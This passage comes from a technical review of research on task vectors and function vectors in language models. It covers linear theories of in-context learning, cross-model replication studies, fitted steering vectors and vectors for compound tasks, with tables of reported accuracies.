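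The theory would also explain why some vectors decode into typical answers. The output matrix acts on the part of the state that contains Yb, a blend of the answers in the prompt, so the vector for capital cities should favour capitals. The theory doesn't explain why a LLaMA vector for translation into English favours "translate", which was not an answer in any demonstration.

### Why one blended demonstration cannot swap two things

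One gradient step on the blended demonstration gives, apart from the step size,

W' = (Yb)(Xb)^T

This matrix has rank one, so all its outputs lie on a single line. For any query x, W'x = (Xb · x) Yb, which is a multiple of Yb.

A rank-one matrix W sends every vector to a single line through the origin, so it cannot perform a task that swaps x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1), which do not share such a line. W can swap two vectors only if y = cx for some number c. Then W x = cx, and W y = c(W x) = c²x. Since W y must equal x, c is either 1 or −1, so the two vectors must be identical or exact opposites.

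Separate demonstrations do not have this problem. For the pairs x → y and y → x, the sum y x^T + x y^T is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which swaps x and y. If the network first blends the pairs with equal weights, both Xb and Yb are (0.5, 0.5), and W' turns x into (0.25, 0.25). This result is equally close to both possible answers because blending loses the information about which answer belonged to which input.

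Dong and colleagues therefore predicted that task vectors would fail on tasks that combine a mapping with its reverse. For example, the answer to "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →" is "d". They tested this prediction on the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, with ten demonstrations per prompt.

| Task | Forward: demonstrations | Forward: vector | Reverse: demonstrations | Reverse: vector | Two-way: demonstrations | Two-way: vector |
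|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| English to French | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| English to Spanish | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Present to "-ing" form | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Present to past | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Singular to plural | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
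| Copying letters | | | | | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Antonyms | | | | | 0.83 | 0.73 |

The letter-case result is the clearest. With demonstrations the model makes no mistakes, and with the vector it usually finds the right letter but picks the case roughly at random. Most of the other two-way tasks are already hard with demonstrations, so a score of 0.35 for French is hard to interpret by itself. The gap between the scores with demonstrations and with the vector is more informative. Across all eight pairs of opposite tasks in the study, it averages 0.07 for a single direction and 0.27 for both together. For copying and antonyms, the two exceptions that the theory allows, it is 0.02 and 0.10.

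### A second explanation for the same failures

The look-up idea predicts much the same pattern without referring to rank. "Change to upper case" and "change to lower case" are two tasks, and a prompt that mixes them should give a vector somewhere between their two vectors, as Xiong and colleagues found for other mixtures. Such a vector combines both tasks but doesn't indicate which one applies to which query. Copying and finding antonyms are each one task, whichever word of the pair comes first, so one vector is enough. This explanation also fits antonyms more naturally, because Dong's condition requires "hot" and "cold" to be exact opposites as vectors, but words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors.

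Taken literally, the rank-one limit also rules out far too many tasks. W'x is always a multiple of Yb, so the blend of "France → Paris" and "Italy → Rome" would give the same mixture of Paris and Rome for every country. Even copying more than one letter is impossible unless all the letter vectors lie on one line, because a matrix that returns every letter unchanged needs a rank at least as high as the number of independent letter vectors. The proposition about identical or opposite vectors concerns only one pair at a time. Dong and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their simulations with linear networks by testing the vectors only on tasks where W itself had rank one, and there the vector did about as well as one real demonstration.

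LLaMA's vectors work for whole alphabets and for many countries, so the information lost in the blend must come from somewhere else, probably the weights. The linear network gets all its information about W from the prompt, whereas LLaMA's weights already store which capital belongs to which country. A blended demonstration can't teach a list of capitals, but it may be enough to indicate that the answer should be a capital. If so, the conjecture describes how the model encodes the task, and the later layers still have to look up the answer.

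### How much one vector is worth

We can also test the conjecture by comparing a task vector with real demonstrations. Dong and colleagues report the figures needed for this, using the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on 33 tasks in five groups. Each vector came from a prompt with ten demonstrations.

| Prompt | Knowledge | Letters and lists | Translation | Grammar and antonyms | Two-way tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
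| No demonstrations, with vector | 68.8% | 86.2% | 73.5% | 85.2% | 50.7% |
| One demonstration | 69.5% | 73.7% | 57.8% | 56.2% | 44.8% |
| Two demonstrations | 78.8% | 85.1% | 75.7% | 76.8% | 56.5% |
| Three demonstrations | 86.2% | 88.1% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 62.2% |

The vector performs almost exactly as well as one demonstration on factual knowledge and slightly better than three on grammar. Its average accuracy over all tasks is 72.3%, about the same as with two demonstrations (72.9%). The comparison favours the vector a little, because the study reports its accuracy at whichever layer worked best, while a prompt with real demonstrations doesn't require choosing a layer.

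A blend can beat a single real demonstration because one example may be ambiguous, like "let → let", while a sum over ten verbs almost certainly includes some informative ones. The word "distilled" in the 2026 version allows for this, but it also makes the claim harder to refute, since a representative demonstration might be as informative as any number of ordinary ones. The phrase "acts as one demonstration" then describes the vector's form more than its effectiveness.

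If each arrow holds a demonstration, injecting vectors at several arrows should provide several demonstrations. Dong and colleagues put demonstrations in the prompt and replaced the hidden state at every arrow with a vector from a different prompt for the same task. With four demonstrations, the 13-billion-parameter model averaged 81.5% without injection, 84.7% with a vector at the last arrow only, and 85.6% with vectors at all five arrows. Two-way tasks improved more, from 70.4% with one vector to 72.5% with five. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the four extra vectors raised the overall average by only 0.3 percentage points.

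These gains are small, given that they come from four additional demonstrations, each distilled from ten. In the linear analysis all the arrows contribute equally, but Dong and colleagues accept that real models rely mostly on the last one. They cite the experiment in which Hendel's group overrode the prompt's task by replacing the state at a single arrow. Only the last arrow can draw on all the demonstrations, so the others may add little.

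### A theory in which the vector is added to the query

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, analyse a one-layer network that keeps the softmax, layer normalisation and the running sum. Its task vector is an offset, as in word-vector arithmetic, and the network adds it to the query to find the answer.

In their model of the data, each task has a direction a, and the items in the task differ along a direction b at right angles to it. Take two countries with vectors 0.1a + b and 0.1a − b, whose capitals are a + b and a − b, with a and b of length one. The attention layer averages over the demonstrations and extracts what they share, which is a. Normalisation gives this vector a length of one, and the running sum adds the first country to it:

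a + (0.1a + b) = 1.1a + b

The result has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the right capital and 0.05 with the other.

Bu and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds this solution if the network trains on sentences that contain a word for the task, such as "capital", along with the country and the answer. The trained network then also works on bare pairs of words. If it trains only on bare pairs, it memorises features of the individual items and never learns to extract a. This would fit the look-up idea well, since the model would learn a relation from ordinary sentences and later retrieve it when given a list of examples. However, the proof assumes that each task has its own direction, at right angles to everything else, so it shows that training can exploit such a structure but not that language has it. Bu and colleagues claim to explain only some factual-recall tasks with one-token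 answers.

Each theory fails on a kind of task that the other can handle. Todd and colleagues pointed out that a constant offset cannot swap antonyms. A rank-one matrix can, but it cannot assign different capitals to different countries. LLaMA's vectors do both tasks reasonably well, so neither theory can fully describe the later layers.

Linear models are still relevant to real ones. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2026) reports that the effect of a task vector passes through a transformer's nonlinear layers in a largely linear way. Vectors added in early layers rotate towards directions that raise the scores of relevant labels, while those added in late layers mostly change in length. A linear model might therefore describe fairly well how a vector makes a whole class of answers more likely. Choosing the right answer within that class also depends on the query, and both theories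 go wrong at this step.

### When small transformers form task vectors

Both theories assume a convenient architecture or convenient data. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) instead trained small versions of GPT-2 from scratch and then looked for task vectors. In one family of tasks, each prompt had a hidden list of six numbers w, and each answer was the dot product w · x, where x was the input. They trained a three-layer network on 76.8 million such prompts, then copied the hidden state at the position of an answer into a placeholder at the start of a new prompt that otherwise contained only a query. With the copied state, the network's mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for guessing. The network did somewhat better with the examples in the prompt.

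The numbers in w vary continuously, so the network can't have stored each task separately. Presumably, the network infers numbers from the prompt, and the vector supplies them to a general method, as in the example of multiplying by 3.

The task vectors were clearest in networks of moderate depth, and around the point in the prompt where further examples stopped helping much. With more examples, the information about the task often spread out again. In an eight-layer network, injecting the vector worked hardly better than guessing. Yang and colleagues suggest that a deeper network can solve the regression in a single pass without relying on an earlier summary. Depth alone cannot explain why language models differ, since LLaMA has at least 32 layers and still forms usable vectors.

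Yang and colleagues' result on the arrow fits Dong's theory less well. They found task vectors only when each answer directly followed its input. When they put an arrow-like token between the two, as in the prompts that Hendel's group used, they found no sign of the task in the hidden states. Yet the linear model forms its blended demonstration in this same format. Yang and colleagues suspect that a language model uses the arrow because it has learned what arrows mean, whereas a network trained on numbers in fixed positions doesn't need a separator. Dong's analysis suggests another possible reason. If the sums at the arrows help only when training disrupts the prompt, training on intact prompts would do little to produce them.

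Training can also create a task vector deliberately. Yang and colleagues added a second term to the usual loss, so that for each example i the network minimised

L_i = ℓ(prediction from the prompt, answer) + ℓ(prediction from the query and τ_i, answer)

Here ℓ is the prediction error, and τ_i is the hidden state at example i in a layer chosen beforehand. The second prediction uses a fresh query and depends on the examples only through τ_i. With this term, injection worked almost as well as the full prompt in eight-layer networks, provided the chosen layer was not too early. Performance on ordinary prompts stayed about the same.

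The new networks performed better on some unfamiliar prompts. In a modular arithmetic task, for instance, they adapted better when the task changed at the sixth example. The benefits on linear regression were slight. A single vector can therefore work as a bottleneck for simple tasks, but ordinary training doesn't always produce one.

### Encoding a task and decoding it

A task vector is useful only if the earlier layers can produce it and the later layers can respond to it. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) calls these abilities encoding and decoding, and tracks how a 12-layer transformer acquired them. Each input had 16 entries, but only four affected the answer. These four always formed one of four fixed groups, and the network had to identify the group.

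At first, the hidden states for all four groups overlapped, and the network treated every prompt as a problem with 16 unknowns. Then the states for one group separated from the rest, and the network began to solve that group's prompts as problems with four unknowns. The same later happened for the other three groups. When Han and colleagues replaced one group's states with the average for another, the error rose sharply if the network already distinguished the two groups and changed little otherwise. Encoding and decoding therefore seem to develop together, which makes sense because neither reduces the error without the other.

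In another experiment, the network learned several types of regression, including ordinary linear regression and a version with many irrelevant inputs. This time the hidden states for the different types overlapped even after training, and the network used many of the same attention heads for each type. It apparently solved them all with one method, which didn't require representing the type separately. Tasks that people consider distinct may therefore not have their own vectors.

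Han and colleagues then collected hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B for 100 prompts per task and tried to identify each state's task from its ten nearest neighbours. The share of correct identifications is the "task decodability". Their tasks looked alike, such as picking the first noun or the first adjective from a sentence, or combining two binary numbers with AND or XOR. The model tended to be more accurate on tasks that were easier to identify. For these tasks, patching in the average state for the right task raised accuracy by up to 14%, compared with about 2% for tasks such as XOR, whose states overlapped with those for prompts with random answers.

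Han and colleagues also tested whether better encoding causes better answers, since the correlation alone doesn't show this. They fine-tuned either the model's first ten layers or its last ten, and separately tried a prompt designed to make the task easier to infer.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Word classes: decodability | Word classes: accuracy | Binary operations: decodability | Binary operations: accuracy |
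|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First ten layers fine-tuned | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last ten layers fine-tuned | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Improved prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Han and colleagues emphasise that fine-tuning the early layers helped more, but those layers also process the sentence and the numbers, so the improvement may not come only from better task recognition. The other rows suggest that decoding is at least as important. With the improved prompt, the task was almost perfectly identifiable for word classes, but accuracy was only 34.4%. Fine-tuning the last ten layers left the decodability of binary operations at 0.43 but still raised accuracy by 40 percentage points. Evidently, a model can represent a task clearly and still lack a good procedure for carrying it out.

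Yan and colleagues tested the decoding step more exactly in their small transformers, where the correct probabilities are known. They replaced the task component of the hidden state with a random mixture of three task vectors, then measured how far the output was from what that mixture should produce. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. For Markov chains, the divergence fell from 0.23 without the replacement to 0.06 with it. It stayed between 0.14 and 0.20 when they used vectors from the same plane but assigned them to the wrong tasks, so the individual vectors matter, not just the plane they lie in.

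The separation between task and query disappeared towards the end of the network. Interactions between the chain and the current token made up about 2% of the variation that the two explained in the third of the six layers, and 51% in the last. One would expect this if the middle layers hold a request and the later ones apply it to the current token, since the right prediction depends on both together.

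### Tasks that vary in only a few ways

The theories so far concern one vector for one task. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, ask how a whole family of tasks might fit into activation space. Suppose each task is a list w of d numbers, but the tasks differ in only r independent ways, with r much smaller than d. Then

w = Uβ

where U is a fixed matrix with d rows and r columns, and β is a list of r numbers that identifies the task. The columns of U span what they call the concept subspace. Instead of estimating d unknown numbers from the demonstrations, a learner that exploited this structure would only need to estimate r.

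Tang and colleagues analyse ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large coefficients. They assume that the relevant and irrelevant parts of the inputs are uncorrelated. The main error in estimating β then grows roughly with the square root of r and shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The irrelevant directions still cause a second error, because they will correlate with the relevant ones by chance in a small sample. The analysis suggests that if a transformer used this method, the information about the task should be concentrated in a few directions, but it doesn't show that transformers do use it. This restriction differs from Dong's rank-one limit, which concerns the answers that one vector can produce for different queries.

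They tested the prediction on Llama 3 8B with 34 factual relations, such as country and capital, and 12 demonstrations per prompt. At layer 30 of 32, they looked for directions in the 4,096-dimensional hidden state that varied together with the target outputs, and kept 73 of them. They then ran the model on corrupted demonstrations, for example with shuffled answers, and patched in all or part of the state from a run with correct demonstrations and the same query. Without patching, accuracy was 40.0% with the corrupted demonstrations and 66.0% with the correct ones. Patching the whole state raised accuracy on the corrupted prompts to 65.5%. Patching only the 73 directions raised it to 60.5%, which closes 78.8% of the gap between corrupted and correct demonstrations. Patching the other 4,023 directions gave no gain.

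Tang and colleagues also tested whether the directions were specific by trying to switch the model to another relation, using states from prompts for that relation. Patching the learned subspace succeeded in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.3% for random directions and 3.3% for a subspace fitted to an unrelated task.

But it is doubtful that the subspace contains the task. Layer 30 is almost at the end of the network, where the state may already contain "Paris" and not just a request for a capital. The clean run had the same query, so patching could transfer the finished answer. The switching test has a similar weakness because it used entities that occur in both relations. The subspace also has 73 dimensions, while the average states for 34 relations can differ in at most 33 independent directions, so it must contain something besides the identity of the relation.

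Patching also takes effect later in the network than task vectors do. It had almost no effect before layer 15 and became much stronger only after layer 21, whereas the vectors of Hendel's and Todd's groups worked best when inserted in the early or middle layers. Taking the clean state from a run with a different query, as Hendel and colleagues did with "Plum", would test whether the patched subspace contains the task or the answer. If it contains the task, patching should still help the model answer the new query, but if it contains the answer, the model should give the answer to the old one.

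## Whether the results hold in other models

Most experiments on task vectors use a few open models, often GPT-J or the first LLaMA models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) applied the two 2023 methods to a much wider range of models. They built function vectors for 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They tested task vectors on 29 of these, leaving out Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 because of changes in the software.

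### A search over layers, heads and strengths

The 11 tasks were antonyms, past tenses, capital cities, and translation in both directions between English and four other languages. The function-vector runs left out Italian, so they covered nine tasks.

A vector might fail in a new model only because the experimenter inserts it at the wrong layer or makes it too weak. Da Silva and colleagues therefore tried many settings. They wrote both methods as one formula,

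h ← αh + λv

where h is the hidden state and v is the vector. For task vectors, α is 0 and λ is 1, and the only choice is the layer. For function vectors, α is 1, and the researchers tried every layer, eight numbers of heads between 2 and 1,024, and eight strengths λ between 0.5 and 64. A model with 32 layers and 1,024 heads has 2,048 such combinations for each task.

Recovery is a model's best accuracy with the vector divided by its accuracy with five demonstrations. If a model gets 80% of the words right with demonstrations and 60% with the vector, its recovery is 0.75. The table shows the share of model-task pairs that passed each level of recovery.

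| Method | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The default settings follow Todd and colleagues, with a strength of 1 and either 2 or 16 heads (2 or 64 in models above 14 billion parameters). With these settings, function vectors came close to normal accuracy in only a fifth of the pairs. The full search raised this share to about half, but in a quarter of the pairs function vectors still reached less than half of normal accuracy.

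The search is biased towards the function vectors, because the reported score is the best from up to thousands of settings, all tested on the same 50 words. Recovery also counts words that the model would have got right without any vector. But eight of the 11 tasks are translation, and four of those translate out of English, where the vectors in the original studies were already weak. A different choice of tasks would change the percentages, so they don't estimate how often a usable vector exists.

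### Models that fail and models that succeed

The study shows each model's recovery only as a shade on a colour chart, so it allows only a rough comparison between families. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters, which come from the Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. Among smaller models, Da Silva and colleagues single out Pythia 6.9B and Qwen 2.5 7B as unreliable. The Pythia result is unexpected because Hendel's group used models from that family in 2023.

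Function vectors were unreliable in some models, such as Mistral v0.3 7B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B. They worked fairly well in OLMo and OLMo 2. Results for Gemma 2 varied and were especially poor in its largest version, which has 27 billion parameters, so size alone does not make function vectors work. In many models, function vectors for translation out of English had little effect.

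Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. On average, it made function vectors work better, especially where the base model did poorly, but it made task vectors work worse.

The number of heads needed also varied by model and task. In GPT-J, a function vector for capital cities built from only two of the 448 heads was nearly as good as any other. In Mistral v0.3 7B, the vector for the same task had no real effect until it included 128 of the 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. Across models, vectors for grammar, facts and translation into English usually worked best with few heads, while those for translation out of English needed 64 or 128.

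Da Silva and colleagues could not explain these differences. They compared the models' numbers of layers and heads, vocabularies, types of attention and other design features, and found no pattern. The one exception was Gemma 2 9B, which was trained partly to imitate a larger model, a method called distillation, and whose hidden states behave unusually under the logit lens. Da Silva and colleagues also suggest that the amount of training text might matter. GPT-J was trained on about 400 billion tokens and Qwen 2.5 on 18 trillion. But these models differ in many other ways, and nobody has trained otherwise identical models on different amounts of text to test this.

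### What a failure rules out

Da Silva and colleagues conclude that both methods rest on flawed assumptions. Their search most directly tests localisation, the assumption that a few heads carry the task. The Mistral result counts against this assumption, at least for capital cities. But a single vector built from enough heads does make Mistral name capitals, so one vector can still convey the task in this case.

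Llama 3.1 70B Instruct also shows how much the results depend on the method. Function vectors were unreliable in this model, but it is one of the seven large models in which task vectors worked reasonably well. If it had formed no compact summary of the tasks, replacing one hidden state should have failed too. Post-training had opposite effects on the two tests, which also suggests that the method matters, because a model that had lost its summaries should get worse on both.

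Even when both methods fail, several explanations remain. The model might spread the information over several positions, or attend to the demonstrations again in its later layers, so that no single hidden state is enough. Either would be evidence against the formula f(x; A(S)) for that model, where A(S) is a single vector at the last token. Or the model might form a usable vector that the procedure damages, for example by averaging away something important or by adding the result at only one layer. Accuracy after injection can't distinguish these possibilities. Disabling the function-vector heads in a model such as Gemma 2 27B could help distinguish them, but Yin and Steinhardt did this only for GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models.

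The replication refutes the stronger claim that the same number of heads and the same strength work across models. Anyone who wants to use function vectors in a new model has to search for settings first, and may not find any that work.

### Vectors fitted to the task

One reply is that the extraction methods are crude and better vectors exist. Four studies replace part of the extraction with fitting and leave the model's weights unchanged.

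Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, stay closest to Todd's method. Instead of choosing a few heads and counting them equally, they give every head a weight and compute a separate vector for each layer,

v_l = Σ_j ω_lj ā_lj

where ā_lj is the head's average output, as before. In GPT-J this makes 448 weights. Gradient descent adjusts them until the model gives the right answers on prompts with shuffled demonstrations. The learned vectors were the best of five methods in 29 of 30 comparisons. Without demonstrations, they raised accuracy on English-French translation to 53.5%, compared with 23.4% for function vectors. They helped much less with synonyms (18.8%), sport (16.0%) and sentiment (10.9%), the same tasks on which Todd's vectors had barely worked. For these tasks, choosing the wrong heads cannot be the whole problem.

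In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Haolin Yang and colleagues go further and train the vector itself. They start with a vector θ, add it to the hidden state at the last token, and adjust it to minimise

−log p(y | x, θ)

over many pairs of a query x and its answer y. The tasks were capitals, first letters, antonyms and four kinds of text classification. At the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the trained vectors averaged 83.5%, while extracted task vectors and function vectors both stayed below 38%. The gap of more than 45 points overstates the weakness of extraction somewhat, because everyone used layer 16 of 32, whereas Hendel's group chose the best layer for each model. The trained vectors were better at every layer, but their advantage was largest in the late ones.

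Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, keep the extraction and train only the strength of the injection. They run each demonstration through the model separately and record the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks at its last token, in every layer. They average these outputs over the demonstrations, giving ā_l and m̄_l. When the model processes a query, every layer then adds a mixture of the stored averages and its own outputs a_l and m_l:

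h_l = h_(l−1) + (λ_a ā_l + β_a a_l) + (λ_m m̄_l + β_m m_l)

Each layer has its own four coefficients, so Llama 2 7B has 128 in total. Li and colleagues train them on the same few demonstrations. On nine classification tasks, the method nearly matched the accuracy of ordinary demonstrations.

The fourth method takes the model's own behaviour as its target, not the right answers. In *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Choi and Sohn run 256 unlabelled queries with and without demonstrations and compare the hidden states at the last token after the final layer. They then use ridge regression to find a matrix W that predicts the difference from the state without demonstrations:

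h_with − h_without ≈ W h_without

For a new query, the method adds W h_without to the final state. This vector is called a Linear Task Vector, although it changes with every query while the matrix W stays the same. In the formula f(x; A(S)), the summary of the demonstrations, A(S), is therefore a matrix of nearly 17 million numbers instead of a list of 4,096, though the 256 queries limit it to at most 256 independent directions.

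The table gives average accuracies. The studies used different tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| What the researchers fit | Model | No demonstrations | Extracted task vector | Fitted method | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weight for each head | GPT-J | 3.2% | 26.3% | 41.2% | – |
| The whole vector | Llama 3.1 8B | – | 37.8% | 83.5% | just under 80% |
| Four coefficients per layer | Llama 2 7B | 58.1% | 66.2% | 75.1% | 76.4% |
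| A matrix | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 70.8% | 75.5% | 82.7% |

The last two rows start high because the model only had to choose among the allowed labels, such as "positive" and "negative". In Llama 2 13B, the matrix method reached 79.5%, about nine points above the best extracted vector.

Kwon, Choi and Sohn also tried a constant vector at the final layer, and accuracy fell to 55.7%, below the model's accuracy without a vector. This is consistent with the earlier success of constant vectors in middle layers, because only the output matrix follows the final layer. A constant vector added there changes each label's score by an amount that does not depend on the query. It can correct a general preference for "positive", but it cannot help the model tell a good review from a bad one.

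### Responding to a vector and producing one

High accuracy with a trained vector shows that the later layers can respond to it, but not that the earlier layers produce a similar vector from demonstrations. Haolin Yang and colleagues train their vectors on single queries with their answers, so the model never has to infer the task from a list of examples. Such a vector could work through a pathway that the model doesn't use on real prompts, as in Makelov and colleagues' toy network.

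Training seems to produce vectors that affect the model in ways extracted vectors do not. Trained vectors achieve 78.4% when added at the fourth token of the query, compared with 2–3% for extracted ones. They also keep some of their effect in late layers, where function vectors lose nearly all of theirs. Under the logit lens, trained vectors for early layers give unrelated words, while those for late layers give words related to the task. A late vector seems to raise the scores of the possible answers directly, without triggering a procedure in the middle layers.

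Li and colleagues distinguish more clearly between the effects of the vector and the fitting. Accuracy hardly changed (74.4%) when they gave the demonstrations random labels before extracting the averages, but it fell to 46.9% when they used random labels to train the coefficients. Most of the information about which label is right must therefore enter through the coefficients. Kwon, Choi and Sohn found that, with fixed default coefficients, the method improved Llama 3.1 8B by only three points over no demonstrations.

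On one task, deciding whether a sentence is subjective, Llama 2 7B scored 52.6% with demonstrations and 73.8% with Li's method. The model does this task badly with demonstrations, so the vector and its coefficients cannot simply be a copy of what it does with them. Kwon, Choi and Sohn found stronger evidence on the same task when they adapted the matrix method to transfer task information from Qwen 2.5 72B to the 7-billion-parameter version. The small model scored 76.0% with demonstrations, 66.5% with its own fitted matrix and 90.2% with the large model's matrix, so it could use information that it had not worked out for itself.

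Haolin Yang and colleagues also tested how the trained vector affects later attention heads, which multiply their input by fixed matrices. They multiplied the vector by the matrices of every later head, added up the results and injected the sum in place of the original vector. This restored much of the gain in accuracy, so the vector works largely by changing what later heads pass on, though real demonstrations may use a different path. Disabling the 10% of later heads with the greatest estimated influence reduced accuracy far more than disabling a random 10%. The influential heads were most common just after the injection point and again near the end of the network.

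It is also unclear what the trained vectors represent. Vectors for different tasks mostly pointed in different directions, but those for two tasks about whether one sentence follows from another were moderately similar. Both tasks use the labels "true" and "false", and the researchers suggest that the labels largely determine the direction. But the tasks are also related in meaning, so this pair can't show whether the labels or the meaning made the vectors similar. A better test would compare unrelated tasks with the same labels.

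Saglam and colleagues compared hidden states in small GPT-2 models trained on regression. When a prompt was longer than any in training, the models' predictions got worse. Adding the learned vectors brought the distribution of final hidden states closer to the distribution for prompts of familiar length. For linear regression, the Kullback–Leibler divergence fell from 1.10 to 0.30 with the learned vectors and to 0.65 with a function vector. This comparison comes closer to testing whether the vector restores normal processing, but different computations can end in similar final states. The learned weights showed no meaningful pattern.

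The results with fitted vectors make it less likely that the failures in the replication occurred because the later layers of newer models cannot use a task vector at all. Qwen 2.5 7B responded unreliably to extracted task vectors, but the matrix method raised its average classification accuracy from 58.8% to 73.6%. However, these classification tasks differed from the tasks in the replication, and none of the four studies tested a Gemma or Mistral model.

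### Newer models, reasoning and mixtures of experts

The 36-model study includes no model released after 2024. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reported that function vectors work in Qwen3 models when the researchers choose the heads separately for each task, but that the same method did not work in Gemma 3. Together with the poor result for Gemma 2 27B, this suggests that something about the Gemma models makes the method unreliable. The problem does not affect every version, since Wang and colleagues obtained usable vectors from Gemma 2 2B by computing one for each prompt.

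*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) also extends the method to models that process both images and language.

There appears to be no published test of whether a task vector persists, changes or disappears while a reasoning model writes out its long chain of thought. *CoT Vectors* (2025) comes closest, with vectors for problems that take several steps. Extracted vectors raised average scores by 2.4 points in one model and 1.1 in another. The gain depended heavily on the layer, and the average over all layers was below the score without a vector. In the middle layers, the hidden states differed from problem to problem and had no dominant direction, which would leave a constant vector little to capture. However, a test on reasoning problems does not show how a model trained to reason at length uses demonstrations.

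There appear to be no published tests on mixture-of-experts models either. In these models, each feed-forward block consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. This design is common among current open models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes models that use 4 of 128 or 4 of 32 experts per token. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) examines Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B. Both use 8 of 128 experts per token, and the Gemma model adds one that is always active.

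In a mixture-of-experts model, the router chooses experts based on the hidden state, so injecting a vector could change which experts process the query. If a task vector for capital cities consistently selected the same experts as real demonstrations do, "looking up a stored procedure" could concretely mean selecting those experts. The vector could also fail because it sends the query to unsuitable experts. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) measures how much each of the 256 experts in Mixtral 8x7B contributes to naming capitals, among other tasks. Its measurements would be a useful starting point, but the study does not inject a vector.

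The attention design could also matter. In every other layer of the gpt-oss models, heads can attend only to the most recent 128 tokens. When the list of demonstrations is long, heads in these layers cannot collect information directly from the first demonstrations. A method that looks for the task in a few heads at the last token may therefore give different results for short and long prompts.

Outside researchers cannot run these experiments on the strongest commercial models. Li and colleagues point out that the methods need access to a model's intermediate activations, which the companies do not provide.

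## Compound tasks, written instructions and longer contexts

Most of the tasks so far have one-word answers, and the model infers the task from a list of examples. In ordinary use, people ask for tables, code and rewritten paragraphs, and they usually describe what they want in words. If a vector represents the task itself, it should also work for longer answers and be much the same whether the prompt contains examples or an instruction.

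### Three thousand tasks

Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, built a set of 3,096 tasks from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with answers by an OpenAI model. They kept only instructions that could apply to at least 30 different inputs, such as "rewrite the given sentence to incorporate a hyperbole", and used two Qwen models to write the input-output pairs. Because many of these tasks have no single right answer, a language model graded each output from 0 to 10 for correctness, and separately for format, meaning whether it was the kind of answer the task required.

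The researchers took task vectors from Llama 3 8B after seven demonstrations and tested every layer on 1,000 of the tasks. The vectors worked best at about layer 15 of 32 for most categories of task, although the layer hardly mattered for editing and describing. Even at the best layer, correctness scores averaged below 3 out of 10. Format scores were higher, so the vector often led the model to give the right kind of answer but not the correct one.

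On some tasks the vector worked about as well as demonstrations. It made the model translate a whole sentence into French, label "World Cup football results" as sports, and turn a statement into a command. It failed on some tasks that require a separate decision about each part of the input. Given "Banana, Pen, Shark", the model with demonstrations labelled the banana a fruit and the pen a writing instrument, but with the vector it only repeated the three words in various orders. When asked for parts of speech, the model with the vector copied the sentence. These are selected examples from one model, but the French sentence shows that the vector can work even when the answer is long.

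### A vector for each part of the answer

Tikhonov and colleagues suspected that the model uses several vectors for such tasks, one for each part. To test this, they wrote descriptions of cars and demonstrated how to convert them into records with three fields, always in the order colour, city, model. A text about a red Rolls-Royce Cullinan in Sydney becomes {"color":"red","city":"Sydney","model":"Cullinan"}.

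They compared two kinds of injection at layer 15. The first injected the usual task vector once, at the arrow. The second replaced the state at each step of the new record with the state from the matching position in the last demonstration's record. The table shows the average probability of the correct next token over 100 descriptions.

| Next token | No injection | One vector at the arrow | Matching state at each step |
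|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The usual task vector had almost no effect. The improvements for field names are weak evidence for separate subtask vectors, because the names are the same in every demonstration. A state that already contained the prediction "color" would produce the same improvement without representing any task. The values are better evidence, since they differ between cars. In one example, the demonstration's car was green and the new car was grey. The state from just before "green" made the model write "gray", while the states from just before the demonstration's city and model did not, so the first state evidently contained something like "now give the colour".

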